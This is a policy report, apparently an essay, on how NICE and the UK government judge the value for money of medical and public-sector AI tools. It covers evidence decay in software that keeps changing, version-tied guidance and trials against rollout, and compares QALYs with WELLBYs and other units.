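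An appraisal committee could do much more with these results than with the fracture studies. The trial used actual practice as the comparator, had radiologists doing their normal work, and measured both staff effort and what happened to the women afterwards. Analysts would still need a model to estimate how many years of life earlier detection adds and how many women receive unnecessary treatment, but they could at least start it with accuracy figures from a real screening programme.

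### Nearly everything looks like good value

Outside NICE, researchers have published dozens of economic evaluations of medical AI, and almost all are favourable. *The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 48 evaluations of AI that tailors diagnosis or treatment to the individual patient. AI saved money in 26 of the 46 main results expressed as cost per QALY and was cost-effective in another 15, so 89% were favourable. *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults* (Gao, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found 40 evaluations published up to July 2026. AI saved money in 21, was cost-effective in 17 and was neither in two, so 95% were favourable.

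NICE also approves most medicines, but often after a price cut, so a high pass rate need not mean that a test is too easy. The published AI evaluations involve no such negotiation, and many use an assumed price. Four of the 40 studies that Gao and colleagues reviewed counted no cost for the AI. One left the cost out of its analysis, two treated the software as free or its cost as negligible, and one assumed that patients would pay for it themselves.

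Few evaluations used observations of AI in practice. In the precision medicine review, 16% used practical trials or studies of real-world impact, and the rest used models. Among the evaluations for older adults, 31 of the 32 on screening or diagnosis used models, although five of the eight on planning or monitoring care used trials. Modelling is unavoidable for screening tests, but 21 of the 40 studies did not report checking the model against other data or results. The studies still averaged about 86 out of 100 on a standard quality checklist, which an evaluation can largely satisfy even when its figure for the AI's cost is a guess.

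The models also tended to leave out how people used the software. Zhang and colleagues found that 40 of the 50 analyses in their review (one study covered three products) included the AI's accuracy, but only three accounted for whether people kept using the tool and six for whether anyone acted on its advice. If doctors ignore half of a system's correct warnings, roughly half the expected benefit is lost, however accurate the system is.

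*Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* (El Arab and Al Moosa, 2025) reached similar conclusions from 19 studies. Most of the studies reported savings or a low cost per QALY, though the review did not calculate an overall share of favourable results. Only four included indirect costs, and many underreported spending on infrastructure. Many also used static models, which treat the AI as unchanging. El Arab and Al Moosa think this may exaggerate the benefits, but it could equally understate them for a system that improves.

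The choice of comparator had one of the clearest effects. Zhang and colleagues converted each result into a net monetary benefit (net health benefit expressed in money) and found a median of $212 per person. When analysts compared AI with the best alternative, such as telemedicine, instead of ordinary care, the benefit was $665 lower on average (95% confidence interval $174 to $1,157). The two figures come from different calculations, but a typical product could plausibly stop being worthwhile when compared with the best non-AI option.

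One of the two unfavourable results in the older adults review shows the effect of a demanding comparator. Researchers compared PARO, a robotic seal for people with dementia, with a plush toy that had no AI. PARO cost considerably more and gave only a marginal gain in health. The result would probably have been more favourable if they had compared PARO with no toy at all.

Zhang and colleagues also found that each extra dollar in the price of an AI tool was associated with $2.94 more net benefit. Charging more for a tool doesn't make it more valuable, but more expensive tools may do more useful jobs, or companies may charge more where they expect hospitals to save more.

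The value of an AI tool also depends on where it is used. Screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, is one of the most studied uses of medical AI. In rural China, where specialists are scarce, one modelling study estimated that AI screening cost about $1,108 per QALY. A Norwegian pilot with 33 women found that software halved the cost per patient. In Brazil, AI cost more and gave similar QALYs. Gao and colleagues describe another evaluation in which AI was worse value than human graders, mainly because the graders' wages were low. An AI tool that replaces labour saves little where labour is cheap, so ranking products without considering where they will be used would be misleading.

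### A checklist for the missing details

NICE helped create CHEERS-AI, a reporting standard for economic evaluations of AI, after a systematic review found problems in the published studies. These included poor input data, conflicts of interest, a lack of transparency and unclear descriptions of what the AI did. Without knowing whether the software advises a doctor or replaces one, a reader cannot judge whether a study's result applies to another hospital.

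The standard keeps 28 items from an existing checklist for all health economic studies, adds AI-specific detail to eight of them, and introduces ten new ones, according to HTN's *NICE launches reporting standards and tool for evaluations of AI technologies*. The new items include how much autonomy the user has and whether the AI learns over time.

Such a checklist makes omissions easier to spot, but it can't supply missing evidence. A researcher could comply fully by stating that the price was assumed and that nobody had tested the software in routine care. An appraisal committee would then know to discount the result, but a minister who read only the headline figure might not.

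### Could the methods tell good products from poor ones?

NICE's committees could distinguish products with some relevant evidence from products with none. They excluded qMSK from routine care while allowing four competing products, and they declined to recommend any of the chest X-ray tools. LungIMPACT later supported their caution about whether the chest X-ray tools would speed up diagnosis, one of the main hoped-for benefits.

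The assessments were much less successful at distinguishing between plausible products. The fracture committee noted that the products probably differ in accuracy, but it had very little evidence on how, so it asked for head-to-head studies. It also set aside the one clearly unfavourable result in its model because that result was uncertain. This was sensible, but the same uncertainty applied to the favourable results.

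Low prices make this harder. At £20,000 per QALY, software that costs £1 per scan needs to produce an average of only 0.00005 QALYs per scan to be cost-effective, or about 26 minutes in full health, if it has no other effect on costs. Almost any real improvement in accuracy would achieve that. When the assessors varied the price by up to £3 a scan, or added £50,000 for installation, the results barely changed. Only changing the assumptions about accuracy made a significant difference. For cheap software, a government would therefore learn more by paying for better accuracy studies than by refining the economic model.

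A ranking by ICER would have the same weakness. Most AI products in the published literature would rank near the top, and the differences between them would depend heavily on the comparator and on assumptions about price and use. Ranking first by the strength of the evidence in the intended setting and by what happens when the software is wrong would be more informative, and is close to what NICE's committees did in practice.

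The fracture products should be a better test of the method. Their two years, counted from publication, end in January 2027, when the companies are due to submit their evidence. If they have collected the evidence NICE asked for, the committee will be able to compare the products using data from NHS urgent care and drop any that don't help.

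## Can an assessment stay valid when the AI system keeps changing?

A medicine that NICE appraised five years ago is chemically the same today, but software rarely goes that long without changing. The makers of the fracture products will submit their evidence in January 2027, and the data will probably come from several versions of each product. Rayvolve's maker has already objected during that assessment that an unfavourable study tested an outdated version.

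NICE commissioned its Decision Support Unit, a research group at the University of Sheffield, to examine how NICE's methods might need to change. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and Health Technology Assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 documents and made 12 recommendations, which NICE is not bound to follow.

They count a system as "frontier AI" if its effects depend heavily on how a hospital sets it up and oversees it, and if it is likely to change after hospitals start using it, regardless of the model's size or power. By this definition, a program that only flags a possible collapsed lung on an X-ray, and that its maker rarely updates, is not frontier AI. NICE can assess it much like any other device.

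### An assistant inside the patient record

Hill and colleagues' main example is an assistant built into patient record software. It runs on a general-purpose language model and can summarise a patient's history, draft notes and prepare follow-up actions.

The supplier may replace the underlying model. The supplier or the hospital may also change which documents the assistant draws on, rewrite its standing instructions (the "prompt"), adjust the safety filters or move its output to a different part of the screen. The product can keep the same name and version number through all these changes.

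Two hospitals can also set up the same assistant differently. One might use it to draft notes that a doctor must edit and sign, while the other lets it fill in parts of the record and start follow-up tasks unless somebody stops it. A favourable study from the first hospital is weak evidence that the second hospital's setup is safe, but a recommendation that named only the product would cover both.

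Hill and colleagues call it "evidence decay" when a sound study gradually stops describing the product in use. Evidence about medicines decays too, because better rivals appear and doctors change how they treat patients. With AI, the product itself also changes, often in small, unannounced steps. Suppose a supplier updates the assistant every month, and each update has a 3% chance of changing its behaviour enough to matter. The chance that no such change has happened is 69% after a year, 48% after two years and 33% after three.

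### The doctor is part of the product

An assistant's effect also depends on who uses it. Suppose it makes a serious mistake in 10 of every 100 draft notes. A careful doctor might catch 8 of those mistakes and leave 2 in the record, while a hurried doctor might catch 3 and leave 7. A test of the software alone would not measure this difference.

Hill and colleagues therefore want NICE to assess the human and the AI together. A committee would look at staff training, how the display shows uncertainty and how easily a doctor can override the software. Screening programmes offer a precedent, since NICE already considers whether staff interpret a test properly and whether patients get their follow-up appointments.

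People also change their behaviour as they come to trust a tool, so even a better model can make the combined result worse. If an update halved the assistant's mistakes to five per 100 notes, but doctors checked less carefully and caught only two, three would remain in the record, up from two before the update.

Assessment becomes harder when the software does more before a person checks its work. Hill and colleagues discuss a system that interviews patients, writes the notes and proposes a diagnosis and treatment for a clinician to review. In a study of 500 virtual urgent care appointments, its recommendations broadly matched those of clinicians. This is reassuring about ordinary cases, but 500 patients are too few to rule out rare but dangerous errors. Even if a study of that size found none, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, or 1,200 errors among 200,000 patients.

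### What were staff using before?

Hill and colleagues, citing work by Canada's Drug Agency, note that some clinicians already use general-purpose AI tools without their employer's approval or any training. By the time NICE assesses an official AI product, the current practice it compares the product with may already include unofficial AI use.

A study can make a product look better than it is by ignoring the AI tools doctors already use. Suppose an official notetaker saves five minutes per appointment compared with typing, and a free chatbot saves four. If 40% of doctors already use the chatbot and the rest type, the official product saves the chatbot users one minute and the others five, an average of 3.4 minutes. A study that compared it only with typing would overstate the saving by nearly half.

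Time may also be the wrong thing to compare. The official product could be worth buying because it protects patients' data and keeps a record that managers can check, even if it is no faster than the chatbot. A committee should ask what staff would do if it rejected the product. If many would carry on using the chatbot, the comparator should include that use, even if the hospital disapproves. Hill and colleagues suggest that NICE could recommend such products only where a hospital has approved the uses, trained its staff and arranged for someone to check the results.

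### One model, many jobs

A supplier can turn one language model into a notetaker, a triage tool and a source of treatment advice with little or no technical change. Each use needs its own evidence, because the uses affect different patients and fail in different ways. For example, omitting a minor symptom may do no harm in a clinic letter, but in a triage decision it could send someone with a heart attack to a pharmacy.

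NICE already judges medicines one use at a time, so a drug that treats two cancers needs evidence for each. Hill and colleagues recommend judging AI systems one use at a time too.

This matters even more outside health care. A council that wanted to use a hospital notetaker on child protection visits could reuse some of the NHS's work, such as checks on the supplier's security. But it would need new evidence on whether the software works when several people talk at once in a family home, and on what happens to a child if the notes are wrong.

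### Guidance with a version number

Hill and colleagues' first remedy is a precise description of the system in use. The record assistant's description would specify its model, standing instructions, information sources and safety filters. It would also specify who uses the assistant, where a person checks the output and which tasks are prohibited. Researchers could then match later evidence to the system the committee assessed.

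NICE would tie its recommendation to that version, set-up and use. This would be unworkable if every change voided the recommendation, because guidance on a product updated monthly would expire within weeks. NICE therefore needs a way to distinguish trivial changes from important ones.

One option is to agree a change plan in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration already has a model for this, the "predetermined change control plan", in which a manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what standard the product must still meet. Under Hill and colleagues' proposal, NICE would use the plan to decide which changes should reopen its guidance, but would not approve the plan itself. A safety regulator's approval would not be enough to decide this, because an update could leave a triage tool safe but make it poor value by referring more people to GPs.

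The guidance would also list triggers for a review. Some would be changes in how the product is used, such as use with a new group of patients or permission to act without a doctor's approval. Others would be problems that emerged during use, such as a series of safety incidents or a jump in costs. For the assistant, NICE might order a review if a quarterly check of randomly chosen notes found serious mistakes in more than 3% of them. A trigger like that would work even if the supplier had changed the product without telling anyone.

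Triggers for review are difficult to set. If they are too strict, suppliers have a reason to make changes quietly, and if they are too loose, important changes escape review. NICE's record is also discouraging. Hill and colleagues say its guidance on medicines often promised a review after a set period, but NICE carried out relatively few. Sometimes nobody knew whether there was new evidence, because nobody had analysed the data hospitals were collecting.

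The last of these remedies is a conditional recommendation with criteria for stopping. For example, the NHS could use a triage tool in a few services while researchers monitored errors, fairness between patient groups and demand on other services. NICE would state in advance which results would lead it to restrict or withdraw the tool. Early use assessment already provides much of what this requires. Hospitals would also need contracts that let them switch a product off, and a way to manage without it.

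The medicines regulator, the MHRA, is working on the same problem. Its *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) reports that its AI Airlock programme tested seven products, including an AI notetaker, between April 2025 and March 2026. The National Commission, whose recommendations the MHRA published, concluded that existing rules mostly suit products that stay the same, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* reports that the government has accepted all 44 recommendations and plans to monitor AI devices throughout their use. NICE could save effort by using the same change plans and monitoring data as the MHRA.

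### What NICE could do soon

Hill and colleagues sort their 12 recommendations into three tiers according to how easily they think NICE could adopt them.

| Feasibility | Recommendations | Why |
|---|---|---|
| High, near term | Justify the comparator; model costs and effects over the product's life; assess the human and AI together; disclose limits and uncertainty | Mostly extends what committees already do |
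| Moderate | Tie guidance to a version, with review triggers; test whether evidence applies to the NHS and plan UK data collection; use conditional recommendations; add a short AI checklist | Fits NICE's plans but needs pilots and agreed definitions |
| Lower, longer term | Require a structured description of the system; require change plans; count the work of buying, connecting and securing it; build a team with the right mix of expertise | Needs information, staff or processes that NICE does not yet have |

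The tiers don't fit together very well, because tying guidance to a version is in the middle tier but depends on the structured description, which is in the lowest. NICE could start with a one-page description that covers the use, the setting, the version and who checks the output. That would leave out a lot of technical detail but still distinguish an assistant that drafts notes from one that acts on them.

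### Too slow for the technology?

Benger's three-year gap between early use and a final verdict looks very long given the pace of AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR estimated in November 2026 that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for three years, it would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold. In two years, it would grow about a hundredfold.

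NICE is shortening the wait, and two years may become common. The fracture products got two years, and *UK NHS Pauses Full Prostate AI Rollout* (Yesil, 2026) reports that draft guidance from December 2026 gives the same to five AI tools that help radiologists find prostate cancer. Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) also covers the decision. NICE can also take a while to decide after data collection ends. *Real patients, real lives*, from NICE, says the pilot of a genetic test that protects newborn babies from deafness caused by an antibiotic ran until June 2026, and that NICE expects to publish its decision by June 2027.

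METR's figure comes largely from software tasks, so it should be applied to medical AI with care. A program that marks fractures, for example, doesn't improve when another company releases a better language model. The figure is more relevant to notetakers, triage tools and record assistants, because their suppliers can switch to a newer model. Even for these tools, a thousandfold longer time horizon doesn't mean notes that are a thousand times better. If 98% of notes are already accurate, accuracy can rise by at most two percentage points.

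If a product only gets better, an old recommendation to use it remains sound, but an old refusal may keep a good product from patients. In 2023, NICE advised against routine use of AI on chest X-rays requested by GPs, and the products have probably changed since. Updates can also make a product worse, so NICE still needs to review its recommendations, but it should probably revisit refusals sooner.

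A health service can start using a product before the final verdict on it. In *Learning While Using*, Wong and McArthur examined 12 early assessments that NICE published between June 2025 and June 2026, covering 89 technologies, not all of them AI. NICE allowed the NHS to use 41 of them while companies collected evidence. The complaint that assessment blocks access is largely mistaken for those 41. It is stronger for the other 48, although NICE may have been right to delay some of them.

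### The cost of delay

*The Risk of Standing Still* (Agarwal, Assamoi and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, argues that governments examine the dangers of new technology closely but treat doing nothing as safe. About eight million people a year die in low- and middle-income countries from conditions that timely, good care could treat. Kenya has 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people and may need over 5,000. In San Diego, software that monitors hospital patients for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, cut deaths in hospital by 17%. Governments that move slowly also lose control, because patients and clinicians start using AI tools without oversight.

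The argument is strong where the alternative to AI is no care, but weaker in an English hospital where a radiologist will read the X-ray anyway. The eight million deaths show the scale of the need, not how many people AI would save. Still, Agarwal and colleagues have identified a real gap. An ICER accounts for harm from existing care through its comparator, but it leaves out the benefit that patients lose while the assessment is under way.

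Delay can cost money too. NHS England forecasts that its technology programme will produce more than £40 billion of benefits over a decade, an average of over £4 billion a year. Delaying the programme would also delay whatever part of those benefits it actually delivers.

The main reply is that a fast rollout can make it impossible to find out whether a product works. Once every hospital has it, researchers have no group without it for comparison. If nobody measured waiting times and errors beforehand, they can't compare before and after either. NHS England's *Planning and implementing real world AI evaluations* draws lessons from 13 evaluations of AI products, only two of which were randomised trials. Most of the others compared results before and after hospitals introduced the AI. NHS England thinks this design suits AI better because suppliers can update their products during the study,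 but it also stresses the need to understand the starting position first.

A weakness of before-and-after studies is that other things change at the same time. If a hospital introduces AI and hires two radiologists in the same month, it is hard to tell which shortened the queue. A randomised trial can also allow for updates if researchers agree to test the service as it develops. The result is then an average across versions, which may be closer to what the NHS is buying.

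### What waiting is worth

An invented example shows when it is better to wait for evidence. Suppose a new AI tool has a 60% chance of bringing the NHS a net health benefit of 1,000 QALYs a year and a 40% chance of causing a net loss of 1,000 a year, through missed illness and wasted money. On average it would gain 200 QALYs a year (600 minus 400), so a minister who had to make a permanent decision today should introduce it.

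But the minister can also run a trial, which in this example is free and always gives the right answer. The table shows the expected total gain in QALYs for a tool with a useful life of five years and for one that is replaced after two.

| Decision | Five-year life | Two-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce it everywhere now, with no evaluation | 1,000 | 400 |
| Wait one year for a trial, then use it only if it works | 2,400 | 600 |
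| Wait 18 months for a trial | 2,100 | 300 |
| Wait three years for a trial | 1,200 | 0 |
| Introduce it in a random half of areas for a year, then decide | 2,500 | 700 |

Waiting a year for a product with a five-year life gives up an expected 200 QALYs at first. In return, the NHS avoids four years of losses if the tool turns out to be harmful. With these odds, waiting is better than immediate rollout only if the answer arrives within the first two-thirds of the product's useful life, which is 40 months for a five-year product and 16 months for a two-year one. Critics of slow assessment are therefore right about products that change quickly, but theirs is a better argument for a faster trial than for no trial.

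Introducing the tool in a randomly chosen half of the country is the best option in both columns. Some patients benefit immediately, and the other half of the country provides the comparison. If the tool lasts five years, this gains 1,500 more QALYs than a national rollout that produces no evidence.

The result depends on the NHS being willing to withdraw a tool that fails. If it would extend the tool to everyone even if it failed, starting with a random half would yield only 900 QALYs over five years, fewer than introducing it everywhere at once. A real trial would also cost money and sometimes give the wrong answer, which would reduce the value of waiting.

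### Learning faster

Several organisations are trying to speed up evaluation. The Health Foundation thinks existing evaluations are often too slow and expensive, and wants to develop methods for evaluating many innovations quickly. It has begun with a study of AI notetaking in the NHS, working with The Healthcare Improvement Studies Institute at Cambridge. *Making rapid evaluation of AI in health care a reality* (Ereira, 2026) describes the charity's work with others in the field.

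The Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* describes a rapid evaluation of AI software in the NHS. In the first phase, researchers reviewed existing evidence and studied how hospitals bought the software and prepared to use it. In the second, they looked at how staff used it and what patients experienced, used national and local data to measure its effect on services, and analysed the costs. Researchers who start while hospitals are still preparing can record how a service performs before the software arrives.

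Faster methods won't help much if permission to use them is slow. The Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026) has called for greater clarity about when work on AI counts as research. Research in the NHS generally needs formal approval, while a hospital can usually evaluate its own service without it. A hospital that introduces a tool in randomly chosen clinics could plausibly be doing either, and six months is too long to spend finding out which if the product lasts only two years.

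## What could stand in for the QALY outside health care?

A healthy pupil who learns fractions from an AI tutor would probably fill in the EQ-5D questionnaire the same way before and after, so the tutor's gain in QALYs would be zero. If the tutor cost £1 million, its net health benefit at £25,000 per QALY would be minus 40 QALYs, however much its pupils learned. A tool that corrects benefit payments might do slightly better, because a family that gets its money on time may be less anxious, but QALYs would not count the food and rent the money pays for. The questionnaire also has no question about whether a court reached the right verdict.

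A government could rank AI tutors against each other, and court tools against each other, without a common unit. Those rankings would help a department that already has its budget, but not a finance minister deciding whether the next £1 million should go to schools or courts. Ministers already make such choices, usually without stating how much learning they would give up for a faster trial. With a common unit, somebody would have to state that trade-off, and other people could then challenge it.

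### Life satisfaction

The WELLBY is the broadest candidate. Britain's official statisticians ask people to answer the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" on a scale from 0 to 10. One WELLBY is a one-point change in that answer for one person for one year. A service that raised satisfaction by 0.2 points for 1,000 people for two years would produce 400 WELLBYs.

Analysts estimate how much a service improved people's lives by comparing the answers of those who did and did not receive it, ideally in a randomised trial, or by looking for patterns in large surveys. They do not ask people to judge the improvement themselves. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) lists some of the results. For example, unemployment lowers life satisfaction by about 0.46 points, on top of the effect of losing income. *Using WELLBYs to demonstrate the social value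 of social prescribing*, by Dayson, Wilson and colleagues, applies the unit to a national programme in England that connects patients with activities in nature.

The WELLBY's main weakness is that small effects on life satisfaction are hard to detect. HM Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000, so software that costs £20 per person per year needs to raise satisfaction by only 0.0015 points to pay for itself. If people's scores have a standard deviation of two points, a trial would need more than 26 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Even an effect of 0.1 points, worth £1,300 a year, would need about 6,300 in each. Many AI tools could therefore be well worth buying even if no survey could show it.

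Some benefits also arrive too late or too rarely for a survey to detect. Education improves people's lives partly through the jobs they get years later, so a survey at the end of term would miss much of what a tutor achieved. If a court tool cut wrongful convictions from 1% of cases to 0.9%, almost nobody would feel the difference. Using the unit also means assuming that a rise from 3 to 4 is worth the same as a rise from 7 to 8.

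### Pounds

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) recommends cost-benefit analysis for comparing shortlisted options in pounds. The analysis counts effects on everyone in the UK, not only on the department that pays. Analysts start with market prices. Where there is no market, they can use standard government values, infer a price from behaviour (such as what people pay to live near a park) or ask people what they would pay.

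The standard value of a QALY is £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, as Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, confirmed in a written answer (Parallel Parliament, *Cost Benefit Analysis*, 2025). The health department used this value in November 2024 to appraise a higher legal age for buying tobacco. The department valued the health benefits at £417 million, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025). At £70,000 each, that implies about 6,000 QALYs.

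The £13,000 value of a WELLBY is in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update its wellbeing guidance, Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, announced no new figure (Westminster Brief, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

HM Treasury reached £13,000 per WELLBY by averaging two estimates. The lower one starts from the QALY. People with no health problems rate their lives at about 8 on average, and the Treasury assumed that a life rated 1 is about as bad as death. One QALY therefore equals seven WELLBYs, and dividing £70,158 (the value of a QALY in 2019 prices) by seven gives £10,023. A small British study had put the point equivalent to death nearer 2, which would raise the estimate to about £11,700. The higher estimate comes from research on how much life satisfaction rises with income. At average earnings of £30,673, it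 implies people would pay £15,649 for one more point of life satisfaction for a year.

The official values of the QALY and the WELLBY don't quite match. A treatment that gives one QALY is worth £70,000, but if analysts recorded the same gain as seven WELLBYs, it would be worth £91,000. A department could therefore make a project look 30% better by choosing WELLBYs. HM Treasury tells analysts to use QALYs where they have direct evidence on health, and warns that adding WELLBYs on top risks counting the same benefit twice. The discount rates differ too. The wellbeing guidance uses 1.5% a year for future WELLBYs over the first 30 years, while NICE usually uses 3.5% for QALYs.

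Valuing a benefits system in money also gives odd results. If software finds that a family is owed £1,000 and the government pays it, the family gains exactly what taxpayers lose, so this transfer adds nothing to the total. However, HM Treasury lets analysts give more weight to money that goes to poorer households. For a group with half the national median income, the weight is 2^1.3, or about 2.5, so the £1,000 counts as roughly £2,500. Whether the software looks worthwhile could depend entirely on that adjustment.

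When a benefit has no credible price, the Green Book suggests calculating how much it would have to be worth to justify the spending. Suppose a court tool costs £2 million, saves £1.5 million and prevents ten wrongful evictions. It is worth buying if preventing each eviction is worth at least £50,000 (the "switching value"). Ministers still have to judge whether it is worth that much.

### What people are able to do

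The economist Amartya Sen argued that governments should look at what people are able to do and be, because people get used to hardship. Someone wrongly refused a disability benefit may eventually say they are fairly satisfied with life even though they still cannot leave the house.

ICECAP-A, a questionnaire for adults, turns this idea into a measure. It covers five things: stability, attachment to other people, independence, achievement and enjoyment. Each has four levels, which allows 1,024 combinations. As with the QALY, the weights come from a survey of the public, and the scale runs from 0 for no capability to 1 for full capability.

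The ICECAP-A, a measure of capability, suits a benefits system better than the EQ-5D does, because it covers stability and independence, and a reliable income affects both. But the UK has no standard money value for a year of full capability and no threshold for what to pay for one, so ranking projects by capability gained could not show whether even the top project was worth its cost. The measure's four levels are also too coarse to register a small improvement, and it still doesn't cover a court's accuracy.

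### Units for a single sector

Education has a version of the QALY, the learning-adjusted year of schooling, which the World Bank helped develop. It multiplies years in school by how much pupils learn each year compared with pupils in a high-performing system. If pupils spend ten years in school but learn 60% as much each year, they have six adjusted years. Analysts can also convert trial results into adjusted years. If pupils in the high-performing system improve by 0.8 standard deviations a year, a tutor that raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations adds a quarter of an adjusted year.

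Researchers have begun to compare AI tutors by cost in a similar way. *StudentBench* (2026) tested AI and human tutors on preparation for the GRE, an admissions test for postgraduate courses, and divided the average cost of a session by the average gain in percentage points. Six AI tutors produced gains statistically equivalent to those from expert human tutors. The cheapest of the six, Google's Gemma 4 31B, cost 918 times less per percentage point than the human tutors.

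This measure is an average, whereas an ICER divides the extra cost by the extra benefit. The difference matters when products vary in quality. A tutor that costs 1p and raises scores by 0.1 points has a better average than one that costs £1 and raises them by five, but most students would pay the extra 99p. It matters less for Gemma, which taught about as much as a human did and is better value because it costs less. The gains are also immediate, and students may forget some of the material before the exam.

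In a British trial closer to ordinary teaching, Google and the maths platform Eedi randomly assigned the type of help given to 165 pupils in five secondary schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that pupils helped by Google's LearnLM model solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, against 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. Expert tutors checked every message the model drafted, so any estimate of cost per learning gain should include their time. A school that removed the tutors to save money would be using a system the trial did not test.

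A school could choose between tutors on results like these without a unit that covers other sectors. But a gain of 5.5 percentage points on maths problems is not obviously equal to 5.5 points on the GRE, and there is no established way to weigh either against a shorter wait for trial. Sector units are also limited to what the test measures, so a tutor that improved marks but made pupils dislike maths would look like a success.

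### Scores and weights

Multi-criteria decision analysis scores options on several criteria and combines the scores using explicit weights, so it doesn't need one natural unit. Suppose officials give an AI tutor 80 out of 100 for its benefit to users and 40 for the strength of its evidence, and give a tool for correcting benefit payments 50 and 80. If benefit to users has 60% of the weight and evidence 40%, the tutor scores 64 and the payment tool 62. With equal weights, the tutor scores 60 and the payment tool 65.

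The method can include things that are hard to price, such as dignity or a right of appeal, and it lets people see which disagreements matter. When officials argue about the weights above, they are arguing about whether to back a promising tool or a proven one. The Rwandan exercise had four criteria but no published weights, so an outsider could not tell what the disagreement was about.

Weights are easy to get wrong because they depend on the range each scale covers. Speed may deserve a large weight if 100 points mean cutting a court's waiting time by a year, but not if they mean cutting it by a week. Careful analysts therefore ask people to compare the full swing from worst to best on each criterion, instead of asking how important speed is in general.

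Scores also have no meaning outside the exercise. A total of 64 does not show whether the project is worth £1 million, or whether the money would do more good in another department, so there is no equivalent of NICE's threshold. The method is probably best for narrowing a long list.

### Maximising health or welfare

The choice of unit reflects an older disagreement about what a public body should maximise. Extra-welfarists argue that Parliament gives the health service a fixed budget to improve health, so NICE should get as much health from it as possible. A patient may also want a shorter journey or a clearer explanation, but in this view these count only if they improve health. Welfarists argue that a benefit is whatever people value, and they measure its size by what people would give up to have it.

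Welfarism is easier to apply across departments, because people can value both a court verdict and a hip replacement. The usual objection is that rich people's wishes count for more because they can pay more. Extra-welfarism avoids this by giving everyone's QALY the same value, but somebody has to decide in advance what the budget is for. That decision is fairly easy for a health service and much harder for a government that buys AI for schools, courts and benefit offices.

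In practice the two sides borrow from each other. HM Treasury applies the same average value to everyone, whatever their income, and NICE takes its quality weights from the public's preferences. They differ more over how to value a QALY in pounds. The Treasury's £70,000 represents what people would pay for one, whereas a health maximiser wants to know what it costs the NHS to produce one. The health department has used £15,000 in 2016 prices for that cost, as the ABPI's *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* notes, though economists dispute that estimate.

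### Three deployments

In an invented example, three AI deployments each cost £2 million. Deployment A improves patients' health by 60 QALYs, B improves people's lives by 400 WELLBYs, and C saves the NHS £3 million.

| Deployment | Effect | Value in money | Value if the NHS spends C's savings on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 QALYs | £4.2 million | £4.2 million |
| B | 400 WELLBYs | £5.2 million | £5.2 million |
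| C | £3 million saved | £3 million | £14 million (200 QALYs) |

At Treasury values, B ranks first and C last. But if the NHS can produce a QALY for £15,000, C's savings could buy 200 QALYs, more than three times what A provides. At £70,000 each, those QALYs are worth £14 million, which puts C first.

The order flips because a pound saved is worth £1 in the first calculation, while in the second it is worth the health it buys, or £4.67. C would stay first under any estimate below about £40,000 for what the NHS spends to produce a QALY. But its lead also depends on the £3 million being cash that the NHS keeps and spends on patients. The second calculation no longer holds if the Treasury takes the money back or if the saving is staff time that never becomes cash.

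The same reasoning has to apply to costs. If the £2 million for each project comes out of NHS care, it displaces 133 QALYs, worth £9.3 million. A and B then do more harm than good, and only C is worth buying. An analyst who valued savings by the health care they could fund, but counted costs at face value, would make almost any cost-cutting software look like very good value.

B's lead over A is much weaker. It disappears if a WELLBY is worth less than £10,500, which is within the Treasury's range. It also disappears if the analyst converts A's 60 QALYs at seven WELLBYs each, because A then provides 420 WELLBYs against B's 400. A minister should treat A and B as roughly equal and look at the quality of the evidence for each. (The three values also come from different price years. A real appraisal would convert them first, though that should not change this order.)

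### One budget pays, another gains

NICE has occasionally had to consider benefits outside health. If a technology greatly benefits another public body, as a drug treatment that reduces crime might, NICE needs the health department's agreement to consider this, and presents the result separately from the main analysis. NICE's manual also allows effects on productivity to be considered where they are critical to a technology's value, according to OHE's *NICE health technology evaluation manual*.

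Benger told the Science and Technology Committee that ministers had rarely asked NICE to look beyond health. His example was cochlear implants, where ministers asked NICE to consider education. *Evidence and interpretation*, part of NICE's 2009 appraisal of the implants, describes studies suggesting that deaf children with an implant may be more likely to attend a mainstream school and may do better academically. But adding education costs to the model made little difference. One implant for a child deaf from birth already looked good value at £13,400 per QALY.

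Education mattered more in the decision on whether children should have a second implant. In the model, a second implant cost £40,400 per QALY, based on a quality-of-life gain of 0.03 measured in adults. People who commented on the draft argued that children would gain more, because better hearing helps them learn language, play and benefit from school. The committee found this plausible. With a 30% discount on the second device, the figure fell to £27,900 per QALY for a gain of 0.04 and £22,700 for a gain of 0.05. The committee recommended second implants for children if the NHS could get the discount, but not for most adults.

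The committee accounted for schooling by accepting a higher quality-of-life weight, although it called the size of the gain very uncertain. This was reasonable for a child's hearing, which affects both health and education, but it would not work for a court tool, because health questionnaires don't measure its main benefit.

Even when there is good evidence of wider benefits, it matters who pays. Suppose the NHS could spend £1 million on an AI hearing test that gains 20 QALYs and saves schools £600,000 in extra support. At £25,000 per QALY, the same money would gain 40 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS, so the NHS should refuse. For the government as a whole, the net cost is £400,000, equivalent to 16 QALYs, so the test is worth buying. But if the NHS buys it alone, patients lose 20 QALYs overall, even if the assessment counts the schools' savings.

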